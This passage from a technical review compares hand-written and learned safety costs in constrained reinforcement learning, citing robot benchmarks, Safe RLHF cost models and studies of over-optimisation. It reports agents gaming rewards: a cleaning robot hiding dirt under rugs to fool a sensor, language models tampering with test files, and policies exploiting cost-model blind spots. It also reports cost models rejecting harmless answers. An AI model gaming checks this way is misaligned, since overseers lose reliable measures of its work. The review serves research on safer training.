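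Safety Gym's overall cost counts a step in a hazard the same as a step in contact with a vase, whether the designer adds up the separate costs or uses the benchmark's single point for any violation. A robot that spends 25 steps of an episode in hazards therefore has the same total as one that spends 25 steps pushing vases.

Knox and colleagues explain why it is hard to choose weights that make some harms count for more than others. Even the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, time lost in court and possibly time in prison, which have no common unit. Harms can also overlap. If one cost covers collisions and another covers repairs, a dent in the car counts twice. And a weighted sum may have the wrong form, for example if a trip succeeds only when the car arrives *and* hits nothing.

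One proposed solution is to express everything in money. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Other harms would need similar estimates, such as how much people would pay to avoid a frightening ride.

Robotics researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions, reads forces, displacements, tilts and torques from the simulator and converts their severity to a comparable scale. It also describes another benchmark, OopsieVerse, which gives every object a health score from 0 to 100 and counts a task as safely completed only if every object stays above 95, so undamaged objects can't make up for a damaged one.

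Constrained reinforcement learning can keep harms separate and give each its own limit, which a single reward cannot do. A designer could allow 25 steps in hazards and none in contact with vases, without deciding how many steps in a hazard are as bad as one step touching a vase. The designer then has more limits to choose, and training has more multipliers to adjust. Separate limits also miss the added harm of behaviors that are worse in combination, such as driving fast and driving close to pedestrians, unless the designer writes another cost for the combination.

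### The limit is one that people would accept

Even a perfect measure of harm needs a sensible number attached to it. Knox and colleagues devised a way to calculate how many crashes a driving reward would tolerate. They compare three outcomes: the car completes its trip, the car crashes halfway, and the car stays parked. If $G$ is the total reward for each outcome, they look for the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

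$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Below this probability the reward favours staying parked, and above it the reward favours driving. The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the number of successful trips for each crash. Adding the half trip before the crash gives the distance per collision:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}.$$

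Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip, nothing for staying parked, and a penalty of 25 for a crash. A successful trip is worth 10 points and a crash halfway is worth 5 − 25 = −20. Driving and parking have the same expected reward when the probability of a successful trip is $p = 2/3$, or two successful trips for each crash. That is one collision every 25 km, and driving scores higher than parking if collisions are any rarer. With a penalty of only 3, a trip that ends in a crash halfway is worth 2 points, so driving scores higher than parking even if that crash is certain. For driving to be worthwhile only when the car averages at least a million kilometres per collision, the penalty would have to be 1,000,000.

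Knox and colleagues could apply this method to nine published rewards. Seven gave a higher total to the crash than to staying parked. None of the nine required driving any safer than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver would have been acceptable. That gap is so large that two qualifications make little difference to it. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the crash rate for their age group by 37, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, whose designers had no reason to aim for safety on real roads.

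The study examines rewards with built-in penalties rather than constraints, so its main result does not carry over directly. In the example, a collision subtracts 25 points and a kilometre adds 1, so driving enough kilometres can always offset a crash. A constraint does not allow this trade, so if anything the result supports Ray and colleagues' case for limits over fixed penalties.

The reason for the low penalties can also affect constraints, though. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. A large penalty can teach a car that still drives badly not to move at all, so designers have a reason to keep the penalty small. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. A Lagrange multiplier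 also changes the penalty during training, but a strict limit can still leave a robot stuck, as it did with Doggo. The designer may then be tempted to loosen the limit until the robot moves, which bases the limit on what the algorithm can learn instead of what people would accept.

Safety Gym's limit of 25 unsafe steps is an experimental setting that researchers still use, for instance in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Using the same limit makes algorithms easy to compare, but meeting it doesn't show that a household would tolerate the robot.

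For driving, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* finds that existing safety standards don't define safety in a form that a reward designer can use. Designers can start from accident statistics, which are better than the statistics available for most other harms. American law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, so Knox and colleagues treat the crash rates of 16-year-old drivers and drunk drivers as very rough bounds on the risk that the public accepts.

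### Can a policy game a written cost?

The assumptions matter more when a policy trains against the cost, because the policy can learn to exploit mismatches between cost and harm that rarely show up otherwise. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, including agents that did a task as specified but broke constraints that nobody had written down. Because the accounts were chosen for being surprising, they cannot show how often this happens, and most documented cases of gaming involve rewards rather than costs.

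In *RLNVR* (2025), researchers trained a language model with separate hand-written penalties for echoing the prompt, repeating itself, showing little variety, following certain patterns and giving empty responses. Each penalty was between 0.1 and 0.3, while typical rewards for good text were between 0.1 and 0.8. Even at their smallest values, the five penalties totaled 0.85. The model learned to echo simple, familiar text, which the researchers interpret as the safest way to avoid several penalties at once. The penalties were meant to improve the text but made it worse, and the researchers solved the problem by cutting them by 60% to 75%. A limit might have helped, since a multiplier stops penalizing the model once the cost is low enough, but the researchers did not test one.

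A small experiment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows how a policy exploits a measurement and how a written cost can prevent this. A robot works in a room of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so a covered cell counts as clean. A robot trained on this reward covered two pieces of dirt, delivered none, and scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor.

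Osei then wrote a cost that added 1 for each piece of dirt the robot covered and 1 more if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Osei subtracted twice this cost from the reward, making it a fixed penalty rather than a constraint with a limit. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Its sensor score was again 23, so the two robots could not be distinguished by that score alone.

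This cost has an unusual property, which is that it measures the gap between the sensor and the truth exactly. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's hands, so

$$\text{apparent cleaning} = \text{dirt delivered} + \text{cost}.$$

If software stopped the robot after a fixed number of these costly events, the true result could be lower than the apparent one by at most that number. Osei did not train a robot with such a hard limit.

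The improvement was incomplete, and the cost was not its only cause. By Osei's accounting, the second robot had a cost of 1. It covered nothing, so it must have ended the run with a piece of dirt undelivered. It also trained for longer than the first robot and learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, later experience overwrote these demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its true performance fell back towards that of the first robot. The written cost removed the reason to cheat, but the robot still needed help to find the honest solution. The test also used only one room layout.

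Osei could write an exact cost because the robot had only two ways to cheat in the room, and both were known. If the robot could also sweep dirt under a cupboard, the cost would miss it until somebody added another term. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can also exploit a badly written reward while satisfying every safety constraint.

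### Harms that a rule can capture

A hand-written cost is sound when instruments can measure the harm directly, people agree on its definition, and the policy cannot hide it from the instruments. For example, if a robot must not exceed one metre per second near people, exceeding that speed is itself the violation rather than a sign of one. The same is true of limits on a robot's grip force or a room's temperature. Someone still has to choose the limit, but engineers can test the measurement and debate the limit separately.

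Current simulators contain many costs of this kind. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, has costs for hitting obstacles, exceeding a speed limit, rising above a certain height, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving a permitted area. Whether such a rule is enough depends on what it is meant to prevent. A speed limit fully covers speeding but only part of "do not injure anyone", because a slow robot can still trap a hand.

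Some harms in software are just as easy to detect. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a language model can get credit for an unsolved problem only by tampering with a file, which a program can detect by comparing the file before and after. A fixed penalty for tampering brought the tampering rate below 20% during training and preserved the model's performance on the real task. Larger penalties worked better. On programming tests outside the training environment, increasing the penalty also reduced one model's cheating from 38% to 15% on one test and from 14% to 3% on another. Some cheating remained even though the detector in the training environment was exact.

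## When does a learned cost model misjudge harm?

Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model scored some harmless responses as harmful. In one example, a user asked for a good place to commit a murder, and the response declined to help and suggested contacting the authorities or a mental health professional. The model scored this refusal 0.985 on a scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). It scored advice on "killing time" at an airport 0.586.

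For a learned cost model to represent harm correctly, annotators must be able to recognise the harm from the text and agree enough for researchers to combine their verdicts, and the written categories must cover what matters. The network must also work on responses the policy has not yet written, and its scores must stay accurate while the policy trains against them. The murder example looks like a failure of the network, but part of it may come from how Pandit and colleagues ran the test.

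### What annotators can recognise

Safe RLHF's annotators don't know who is asking or what that person will do with the answer, and they may not notice a wrong drug dose or a security flaw in code. If they mark such a response as safe, the cost model learns to do the same.

Pandit and colleagues avoid guessing at the user's intent by labeling a response unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone do harm. One of their prompts asks how citizens in a dystopian novel could smuggle information past surveillance. The response suggests secret codes, messages hidden in art, encrypted networks and notes in bottles. They label this response unsafe, and their cost model scores it 0.994. Many novelists would call the response harmless, but the model correctly reproduced the standard behind its labels.

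The choice of harm categories also affects which responses are labeled harmful. When asked how to launder money through a business, the policy trained by Pandit and colleagues replied that this is not possible because it is illegal. They count the answer as safe because it doesn't help a criminal. But the answer is false, and Safe RLHF's 14 categories include misinformation about laws, so an annotator who applied that category strictly could label the answer harmful.

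### How much agreement is enough?

In the BeaverTails data, two annotators agreed on about 82% of safety labels and 61% of harmlessness rankings. A rough calculation shows what these figures imply. Suppose there is a correct verdict for each item, and each annotator independently gives it with probability $p$. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Majority votes are much more reliable for labels than for rankings. The 82% agreement on labels corresponds to a $p$ of about 90%, so a majority of three such annotators would be right about 97% of the time. For rankings, $p$ is about 73%, and a majority of three would be right about 82% of the time.

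Annotators in Safe RLHF's first round agreed on about 67% of their safety judgements, which by the same calculation corresponds to a $p$ of 79%. Even a perfect cost model would match a single annotator's ranking only 79% of the time, so the reported ranking accuracy of 74% is about five points below the maximum.

Agreement among annotators is weaker evidence of accuracy when their judgments are not independent. Annotators with similar backgrounds can make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong verdict. Dai and colleagues also found that annotators struggled to understand the artificial separation of helpfulness from harmlessness. They wrote two guides explaining the distinction and met often, sometimes daily, with the annotation firm's quality-control team to settle unclear cases. Some of the agreement therefore comes from training annotators to apply the researchers' standard.

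*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset, combines human and AI annotation and reports higher consistency than BeaverTails. But if annotators see the same AI suggestion before they decide, some of that consistency may come from the suggestion.

Averaging also hides disagreement that may matter. If 40% of annotators would call a response harmful, its cost under the Bradley-Terry reading is $\ln(0.4/0.6) = -0.41$, so it counts as safe under a limit of zero. If those 40% belong to a group that the response insults, the majority may be poorly placed to judge its harm.

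### A rival team's test

Pandit and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's cost model with their own, a classifier trained only on labels of safe and harmful responses. They used both teams' policies to respond to 1,000 prompts from their test set, then scored every response with both cost models. Human experts then checked the responses that each cost model had rated safe.

| Policy that wrote the responses | Cost model | Passed as safe | Confirmed safe | Found unsafe |
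|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 56 |

The experts confirmed more than 90% of the passes in every row, so a pass from either cost model was about equally reliable. The models differed in how many safe responses they rejected. At least 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses were safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 86 of them and rejected at least 628. It also passed eight unsafe responses, so its accuracy was at most 36%.

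The testers had a reason to want this result, since they were promoting a replacement. Their test prompts also came from the same collection as their cost model's training data. A human expert on the team wrote and labelled about 2,280 of the collection's 3,680 examples, many of them harmless responses with alarming words. The CS-RLHF cost model had therefore been trained on this kind of example, labelled by the same standard as the test.

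### XSTest

XSTest, a public benchmark, provides a more independent set of prompts for the comparison. *RewardAnything* (2025) says XSTest is meant to find models that refuse safe requests because they resemble unsafe ones. The benchmark has 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming and 200 harmful ones. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests reward models, gives "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?" as an example of the harmless prompts and "How to make a bomb?" as an example of the harmful ones.

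XSTest normally measures whether a language model answers or refuses. Pandit and colleagues adapted it to cost models by scoring both policies' responses and computing

$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \frac{\text{correct on harmless prompts}}{250} + 0.3 \times \frac{\text{correct on harmful prompts}}{200}.$$

| Policy that wrote the responses | Judge | Correct, harmless prompts | Correct, harmful prompts | Score |
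|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF cost model | 18 | 14 | 0.07 |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF cost model | 225 | 187 | 0.91 |
| Safe RLHF | Humans | 221 | 179 | 0.89 |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF cost model | 86 | 51 | 0.32 |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF cost model | 241 | 193 | 0.96 |
| CS-RLHF | Humans | 225 | 191 | 0.92 |

Safe RLHF's cost model did badly on both the harmless and the harmful prompts, although a cost model that flags almost everything should do well on the harmful ones. The count for harmful prompts therefore seems to record how often the cost model accepted the response as a proper refusal. If so, both halves of the score rise when a cost model passes responses, and one that passed everything would score a perfect 1.

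The human counts are therefore a better standard than the maximum score. The Safe RLHF cost model's counts were far below the human counts, which supports the claim that it is too strict. The CS-RLHF cost model's counts were slightly above them. On the Safe RLHF policy's responses, that model accepted at least eight answers to harmful prompts that humans did not count as correct refusals.

*RewardBench* (2024), another test of reward models, uses XSTest without a threshold. It gives the reward model a compliant response and a refusal to the same prompt and checks which scores higher. Its 154 pairs for harmful prompts would suit a cost model well, because compliance should always receive a higher cost than refusal. A cost model whose scores were all too high by the same amount would still pass.

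### What could explain the gap?

Dai and colleagues reported about 86% accuracy on safety labels for their later cost models and the one trained on all three rounds. Pandit and colleagues found nearly the same problem on Safe RLHF's own data, so harder prompts seem unlikely to fully explain the drop. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test set, Safe RLHF's cost model flagged all 534 harmful responses and 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Labeling every response harmful would have been 53.4% accurate. A version of the CS-RLHF cost model trained on Safe RLHF's training data reached 97.0%.

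One team's model scores about 86% when its makers test it and 58% when a rival team does, even though the data come from the same source. Unusual prompts therefore can't account for the whole gap.

A third team's results make it less likely that the cost model has a general tendency to reject safe responses. When Peng and colleagues used the released cost model to score responses from the released Safe RLHF policy, 90.58% passed, but GPT-4 rated only 51.16% as safe. The cost model looks too lenient in their experiments, whereas it looks far too strict in those of Pandit and colleagues. The prompts differed, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between pass rates of 91% and 9%.

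A plausible explanation is that the teams read the scores differently. Safe RLHF's costs can be any positive or negative number, with zero as the border between safe and harmful. PKU-Alignment, the group that released the models, shows scores as low as −9.4 in its example for the first cost model. Pandit and colleagues print scores between 0 and 1, so they must have converted them. If they used the sigmoid function, the airport advice had a cost of only 0.35, and a small upward shift in all scores would be enough to put it above zero.

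Reading the score at the wrong token can also make a cost model appear to misjudge harm. The model outputs a score at every token, which is a word or part of a word, but Safe RLHF uses only the score at the end of the response. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model* page for version 2.0 gives the example of a friendly greeting whose scores start at 1.2, climb to 3.6 and fall to −1.3 by the fourteenth token. Averaging these scores or reading one too early would classify the greeting as harmful. The example also wraps the exchange in a fixed template, and omitting it could shift the scores. No evidence shows that Pandit and colleagues made any of these mistakes.

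A shift in the scores would not explain every example, though. The refusal to discuss murder scored 0.985, higher than the 0.839 for the advice on evading surveillance, which Pandit and colleagues label unsafe. Moving the threshold cannot reverse that order. The examples are consistent with the cost model reacting to alarming words, but Pandit and colleagues chose them to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

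Researchers could test the mismatch with little effort by rescoring the 1,000 responses with each released cost model, using the documented format and a threshold of zero on the final number. Until someone does this, the figures of 94 passes and 0.07 are weak evidence about how Safe RLHF's cost model behaved during its own training.

### Do rankings overwhelm labels?

Pandit and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect positive costs for safe responses. Ranking $k$ responses to one prompt produces $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels. With five responses there are ten comparisons and five labels, and the ratio grows with $k$. They argue that the rankings can therefore outweigh the labels. If one safe response is slightly worse than another, repeated comparisons could push the worse one's cost above zero.

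Their example fixes the cost of a very safe response at −0.9 and asks where training would put the cost $C$ of a slightly worse one that also has a safe label. They write the relevant part of the loss as

$$-N\log\sigma(C + 0.9) \;-\; k\log\sigma(-C),$$

where $N = k(k-1)/2$. The first term pushes $C$ up, away from −0.9, and the second pushes it down, below zero. With five responses, the two balance at a cost just above zero.

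The loss printed in Dai and colleagues' paper instead adds a label term for each response in every pair, so a response that appears in four comparisons gets four label terms. In the example, each comparison adds one label term for the slightly worse response, so $N$ replaces $k$ in the second part of the formula. The table shows the balance point under each weighting.

| Responses | Comparisons | $C$ if each label counts once | $C$ if labels count in every pair |
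|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.12 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.12 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.31 | −0.45 |

Safe RLHF collected three to six responses per prompt, a range in which it matters how many times the loss counts each label. If each label counted once, the response would cross the border between safe and harmful at five responses per prompt. Under the loss printed in the paper, the number of responses makes no difference.

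Training would give every response in a set of safe responses a negative cost, however annotators rank them, as long as the network can set each cost separately. If the highest cost in the set is positive, a comparison can push it up with a force of at most one half, because that response already scores at least as high as the other one. The label term in the same pair pushes it down with a force of $\sigma(C)$, which is more than one half when the cost $C$ is positive. Training would therefore lower the highest cost until it was below zero.

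The example has another problem under either weighting. Its rankings and labels conflict only because it holds the first cost at −0.9. When all the responses are safe, the network can satisfy both by lowering every cost. With five responses and the weighting that Pandit and colleagues use, costs of −0.9 and 0.12 give a loss of 6.85. Costs of −6 and −3 give a loss of 0.73, rank the responses in the same order and put both on the safe side.

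The same paper misreads the loss in a second example, where a safe response has a cost of −0.92 and a harmful one has a cost of 2.61. It reports a loss of 12.2 as evidence that Safe RLHF penalizes a model that is already right, but it puts the safe response in the position that Dai and colleagues reserve for the more harmful one. With the responses in their proper positions, the loss is 0.44. Even with them reversed, it is 3.96, not 12.2.

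The argument about numbers of comparisons therefore fails for the loss as printed. If the released training code weights labels differently, the first problem could return. A real network also can't set each cost separately, because the same weights score every response. If annotators usually rank the response that mentions poison as the more harmful of two safe ones, the network may learn to add cost for the word "poison" everywhere. The labels reduce this effect but may not remove it for rare kinds of response. Rankings could then cause the sensitivity to keywords that Pandit and colleagues describe, but for a different reason from the one they give.

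### When a policy trains against the score

A cost model can do well on a test set and still fail during training, because training pushes the policy toward high-reward responses, including harmful ones that the cost model misses. Suppose a cost model flags 99 of every 100 phrasings of a harmful answer. If the reward model scores that answer above a refusal, the policy does best by using the one phrasing that isn't flagged. A system that writes ten harmful answers and keeps any that pass has about a 10% chance of finding one, and with 100 answers the chance is 63%.

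Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. When a system picks the best of several responses, their formula for the stand-in's score is

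$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the true score peaks at 4 when $d$ is 4 and is back to zero when $d$ is 8. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not give a better true score at the same distance from the start.

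Peng and colleagues' results show a milder version of the problem in a cost model. Before training, Safe RLHF's cost model classified about 20 percentage points more of Alpaca-7B's responses as safe than GPT-4 did. After Safe RLHF, the gap was 39 points. For Llama3.2-3B, it grew from 20 points to 31. The number of responses GPT-4 classified as safe roughly doubled in both cases, so the policies became safer by that measure. The cost model's scores overstated the improvement, but harm did not increase as it would in full over-optimisation.

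The 1,000-prompt test shows no sign that the policy trained against the newer CS-RLHF cost model learned to exploit it. If it had, the experts should have found more harmful responses among those the cost model passed. They found 56 from that policy, compared with 72 from the Safe RLHF policy. Pandit and colleagues also print two harmful answers that attackers could draw from their policy. The cost model correctly scores both as harmful, at 0.92 and 0.89, but the policy had not learned to avoid giving them.

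Their theory still allows for over-optimisation. Their upper bound on the effect of errors in the reward and cost models grows with $n$, the number of responses from which the system picks the best. In a small test with 80 prompts and ten candidates each, a human expert judged 76 of the selected CS-RLHF responses (95%) and 49 of the selected Safe RLHF responses (61%) to be safe. The two policies achieved similar rates, 93.6% and 64.0%, with single responses on another sample of prompts, so choosing among ten brought little visible gain in safety.

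A cost limit gives some protection that a fixed penalty does not, because the multiplier shrinks once the policy meets the limit. But training still rewards helpful responses, and a harmful answer that the cost model wrongly rates as safe can earn a high reward without raising the measured cost.

### Fresh labels

Safe RLHF's main defence is to have annotators label the latest policy's responses in every round. Dai and colleagues sampled these responses at four levels of randomness, from almost none to slightly more than normal, so annotators saw more than the policy's most likely answers.

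The policy produced far fewer harmful responses after three rounds, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the fresh labels. Measuring that would require comparing the policy with one trained for equally long against the first cost model alone. Fresh labels also give no protection within a round, because the cost model is frozen until the round ends.

They cannot correct errors that annotators share, either. If annotators don't recognise a harmful chemical recipe, another round adds more wrong labels.

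### Classifiers trained on labels alone

Pandit and colleagues trained the CS-RLHF cost model on 2,500 labelled examples, without any rankings. They started from a chat version of LLaMA-2-7B and adjusted only its last six layers and a new output layer. To see how much the cost model helps a policy, they trained four policies with each combination of cost model and training objective. The table shows the results on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of adversarial prompts. WildGuard is a safety classifier from another team.

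| Cost model | Training objective | Safe, by humans | Safe and helpful, by humans | Safe, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The new cost model raised the share of safe responses by 14 percentage points with the Lagrangian method and by 24 with the rectified penalty. WildGuard's figures are close to the human ones, so the improvement does not depend only on the team's judgement. These results are better evidence for the cost model than the count of 94 passes, because they measure what the trained policies wrote.

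Removing the rankings may not have caused the improvement, because the new cost model also started from a different network, which had already been through safety training, and its data concentrated on attacks like those in the test. Dai and colleagues made a closer comparison when they replaced their cost model with a plain safety classifier, and harmlessness improved much less. The two results are compatible if good labels and a good starting network matter more than the choice of loss.

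On 1,172 prompts, Pandit and colleagues counted slightly fewer safe responses from their policy (919) than from SACPO (922), an earlier method that did not train against their cost model. But their policy gave more responses that were both safe and helpful, 827 compared with SACPO's 783.

The paper acknowledges that 2,500 examples cannot cover every kind of harm and that a binary label does not measure severity. Its reported 98% accuracy on held-out attacks is based on only 48 examples. Conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns remained difficult. The paper's policy failed in two of five such conversations and Safe RLHF's failed in three, but five conversations are too few to show which policy is better.

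### Ensembles and uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. If three cost models give a response −4, −3 and 2, the average is −1.7 and the response seems safe. A cautious designer can instead use the highest score, which classifies the response as harmful. Harmful text then passes only if all three models score it as safe. HC-RLHF's pessimistic training looks similar, but it uses the spread of one model's costs across many responses rather than the disagreement among several models about one response.

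Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested cautious ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. The ensembles almost eliminated over-optimisation when the system picked the best of several responses. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

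In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce the problem but do not remove it, because models in the same ensemble often make similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, than when they differed only in the final stage. A designer who trains three copies of one network on the same labels can therefore expect less protection than three independent models would give.

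The cautious rule of taking the highest score from several cost models also reduces helpfulness, because it can only raise a response's cost. If each model overestimates the harm of responses containing a different set of alarming words, the ensemble will overestimate it for all of them. It may be more useful to send responses on which the models disagree to human annotators, who can label them before the next round.

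## What happens when robots get learned costs and language models get written rules?

Almost all the hand-written costs discussed so far are used for robots and simulated cars, and almost all the learned ones are used for language models. An apparent difference between hand-written and learned costs may therefore be a difference between robots and text. For example, a simulated robot takes hundreds of small steps in an episode, while a chat model writes one response. Researchers have also tried learned costs for robots and written rules for language models, which helps to separate the two explanations.

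### Learning a cost from labelled runs

A designer may be unable to list every unsafe behaviour, so *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) assumes that the designer has a reward and a cost limit but no cost function. Its method, RLSF, repeats three steps.

1. *Feedback.* The robot completes some runs. An evaluator watches a run, which the system then divides into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if the robot did anything unsafe at any point in it.
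2. *Cost learning.* A network learns from these labels to predict whether each single step is safe.
3. *Policy training.* PPO-Lagrangian trains the policy with the network's predictions as a 0/1 cost.

The second step is difficult because one label covers many steps. The obvious approach multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps are safe and compares the product with the label. But if a segment has 1,000 steps and each is safe with probability 0.99, the product is only 0.00004, and training on such small numbers is unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. For a step that appears $n_{\text{safe}}$ times in safe segments and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ times in unsafe ones, the best prediction is

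$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

The step costs 1 if this probability is below one half and 0 otherwise.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its probability of being safe is 0 and its cost is 1. A harmless step can also get a cost of 1. Suppose robots often pass a harmless spot just before they hit a hazard, so that the spot appears in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones. Its probability of being safe is then 0.4, and the network treats it as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost can overestimate the true cost but never underestimate it, so a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. The proof assumes correct labels and feedback on every kind of step, and it guarantees zero error only when each segment is a single step.

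RLSF groups similar states and shows the evaluator only runs that contain enough states from groups not seen before. As the policy's behavior becomes more repetitive, RLSF sends the evaluator fewer runs. In one test, this method used about 1,950 queries and gave better results than choosing 2,000 runs at random or by the network's uncertainty.

### How close does the learned cost come to the true one?

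The simulator provides the true cost, so training with it can be compared directly with training on a learned cost. The table shows the average reward and true cost per episode in four tasks. The PPO-Lagrangian results with the true cost come from the best of six training runs, while the learned-cost results are averages over six runs, so the comparison favours the true cost.

| Task | Limit | True cost given: reward / cost | Cost learned: reward / cost |
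|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, Point robot | 40 | 26.16 / 34.19 | 24.65 / 35.08 |
| Goal, Car robot | 40 | 27.37 / 41.67 | 24.28 / 41.25 |
| Push, Point robot | 35 | 6.00 / 26.08 | 2.68 / 30.51 |
| Push, Car robot | 35 | 3.07 / 20.53 | 1.54 / 27.69 |

In the Goal tasks, the learned cost cut the reward by 6% and 11%. In the Push tasks, it cut the reward by about half, but the robots stayed within the limit. The Car robot slightly exceeded the limit in the Goal task with either cost, so learning the cost doesn't explain that failure.

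These four tasks required a label for every step of each run shown, because the robots touch small obstacles only briefly. Seven other tasks needed only one label per episode. In one of them, a Point robot had to circle inside a boundary, with no violations allowed. With the learned cost, it earned a reward of 36.42 and was outside the boundary in 1.9% of steps, compared with 45.26 and 0.4% with the true cost. A two-legged Walker with a speed limit earned a reward with the learned cost that was within 6% of the best run with the true cost, and both policies broke the limit in fewer than 0.2% of steps.

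Low and Kumar's TraCeS must learn the cost limit as well as the cost. The evaluator gives one label to a run, or part of one, without revealing the limit, which was 25 unsafe steps. TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 in all 12 tasks they tested. In the eight tasks of their main comparison, PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost and limit, exceeded the limit in three, with average costs of 28.3, 29.1 and 29.1.

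TraCeS had a better safety record than PPO-Lagrangian with less information, which is partly explained by their different targets. TraCeS is designed to make at least 90% of runs safe, which usually keeps the average cost well below the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian is designed to keep the average cost at the limit. TraCeS also has drawbacks in some tasks. In HalfCheetah, a running task with a speed limit, the reward fell by 21%, and the cost rose from 2.1 to 22.4.

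The learned cost in TraCeS typically peaks just after the 25th unsafe step, when the evaluator's verdict changes from safe to unsafe, with smaller peaks near other unsafe steps. The network has learned when a run goes over the limit, which is what the labels record, rather than copying the simulator's 0/1 cost.

In both papers, a script generated the labels from the simulator's hand-written cost. The results show that a network can mostly recover a safety rule from coarse labels, but they don't test whether people can recognise danger in a robot's run more completely than a rule can. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is noisier and call for experiments with people.

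### Costs inferred from demonstrations

A designer can also infer the cost from safe demonstrations, without labels. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, represent each moment of a demonstration as a list of measurements, such as the robot's speed and its distance from hazards in 16 directions. A decision tree draws boxes around the combinations of measurements that occur in the demonstrations. The cost is 0 inside the boxes and 1 outside them.

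The result is a list of rules that a person can read. In a simple example, a robot crosses a square room whose sides have length 1, and the demonstrators always go around a forbidden area. The tree first gives six rules, most of which exclude places the robot has no reason to visit. During training, the system counts how often the new policy breaks each rule and deletes the rules it rarely breaks. One rule remains, which forbids the robot from being more than 0.3 up the room while it is between 0.1 and 0.7 of the way across. This deletion is meant to keep the real prohibitions, which a reward-seeking policy should keep breaking because they block shortcuts that the demonstrators gave up.

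In Safety Gym's Goal and Push tasks, policies trained on these rules came close to the reward and true cost of the demonstrator, a policy trained with the true cost. Rules from one task worked much less well in the other. The table compares results for a Point robot trained on rules from its own task and from the other task.

| Source of the rules | Trained on Goal: reward / true cost | Trained on Push: reward / true cost |
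|---|---|---|
| Goal demonstrations | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 |
| Push demonstrations | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 |

Both tasks prohibit entering hazards, so a designer could write that rule once and use it in both. The demonstrations also show how fast a robot moves when it pushes a box and how close it usually comes to objects, and the tree can't separate these habits from safety rules. The Push rules were so strict that a robot in the Goal task earned almost no reward, while the Goal rules were so lenient that the safety cost in the Push task doubled.

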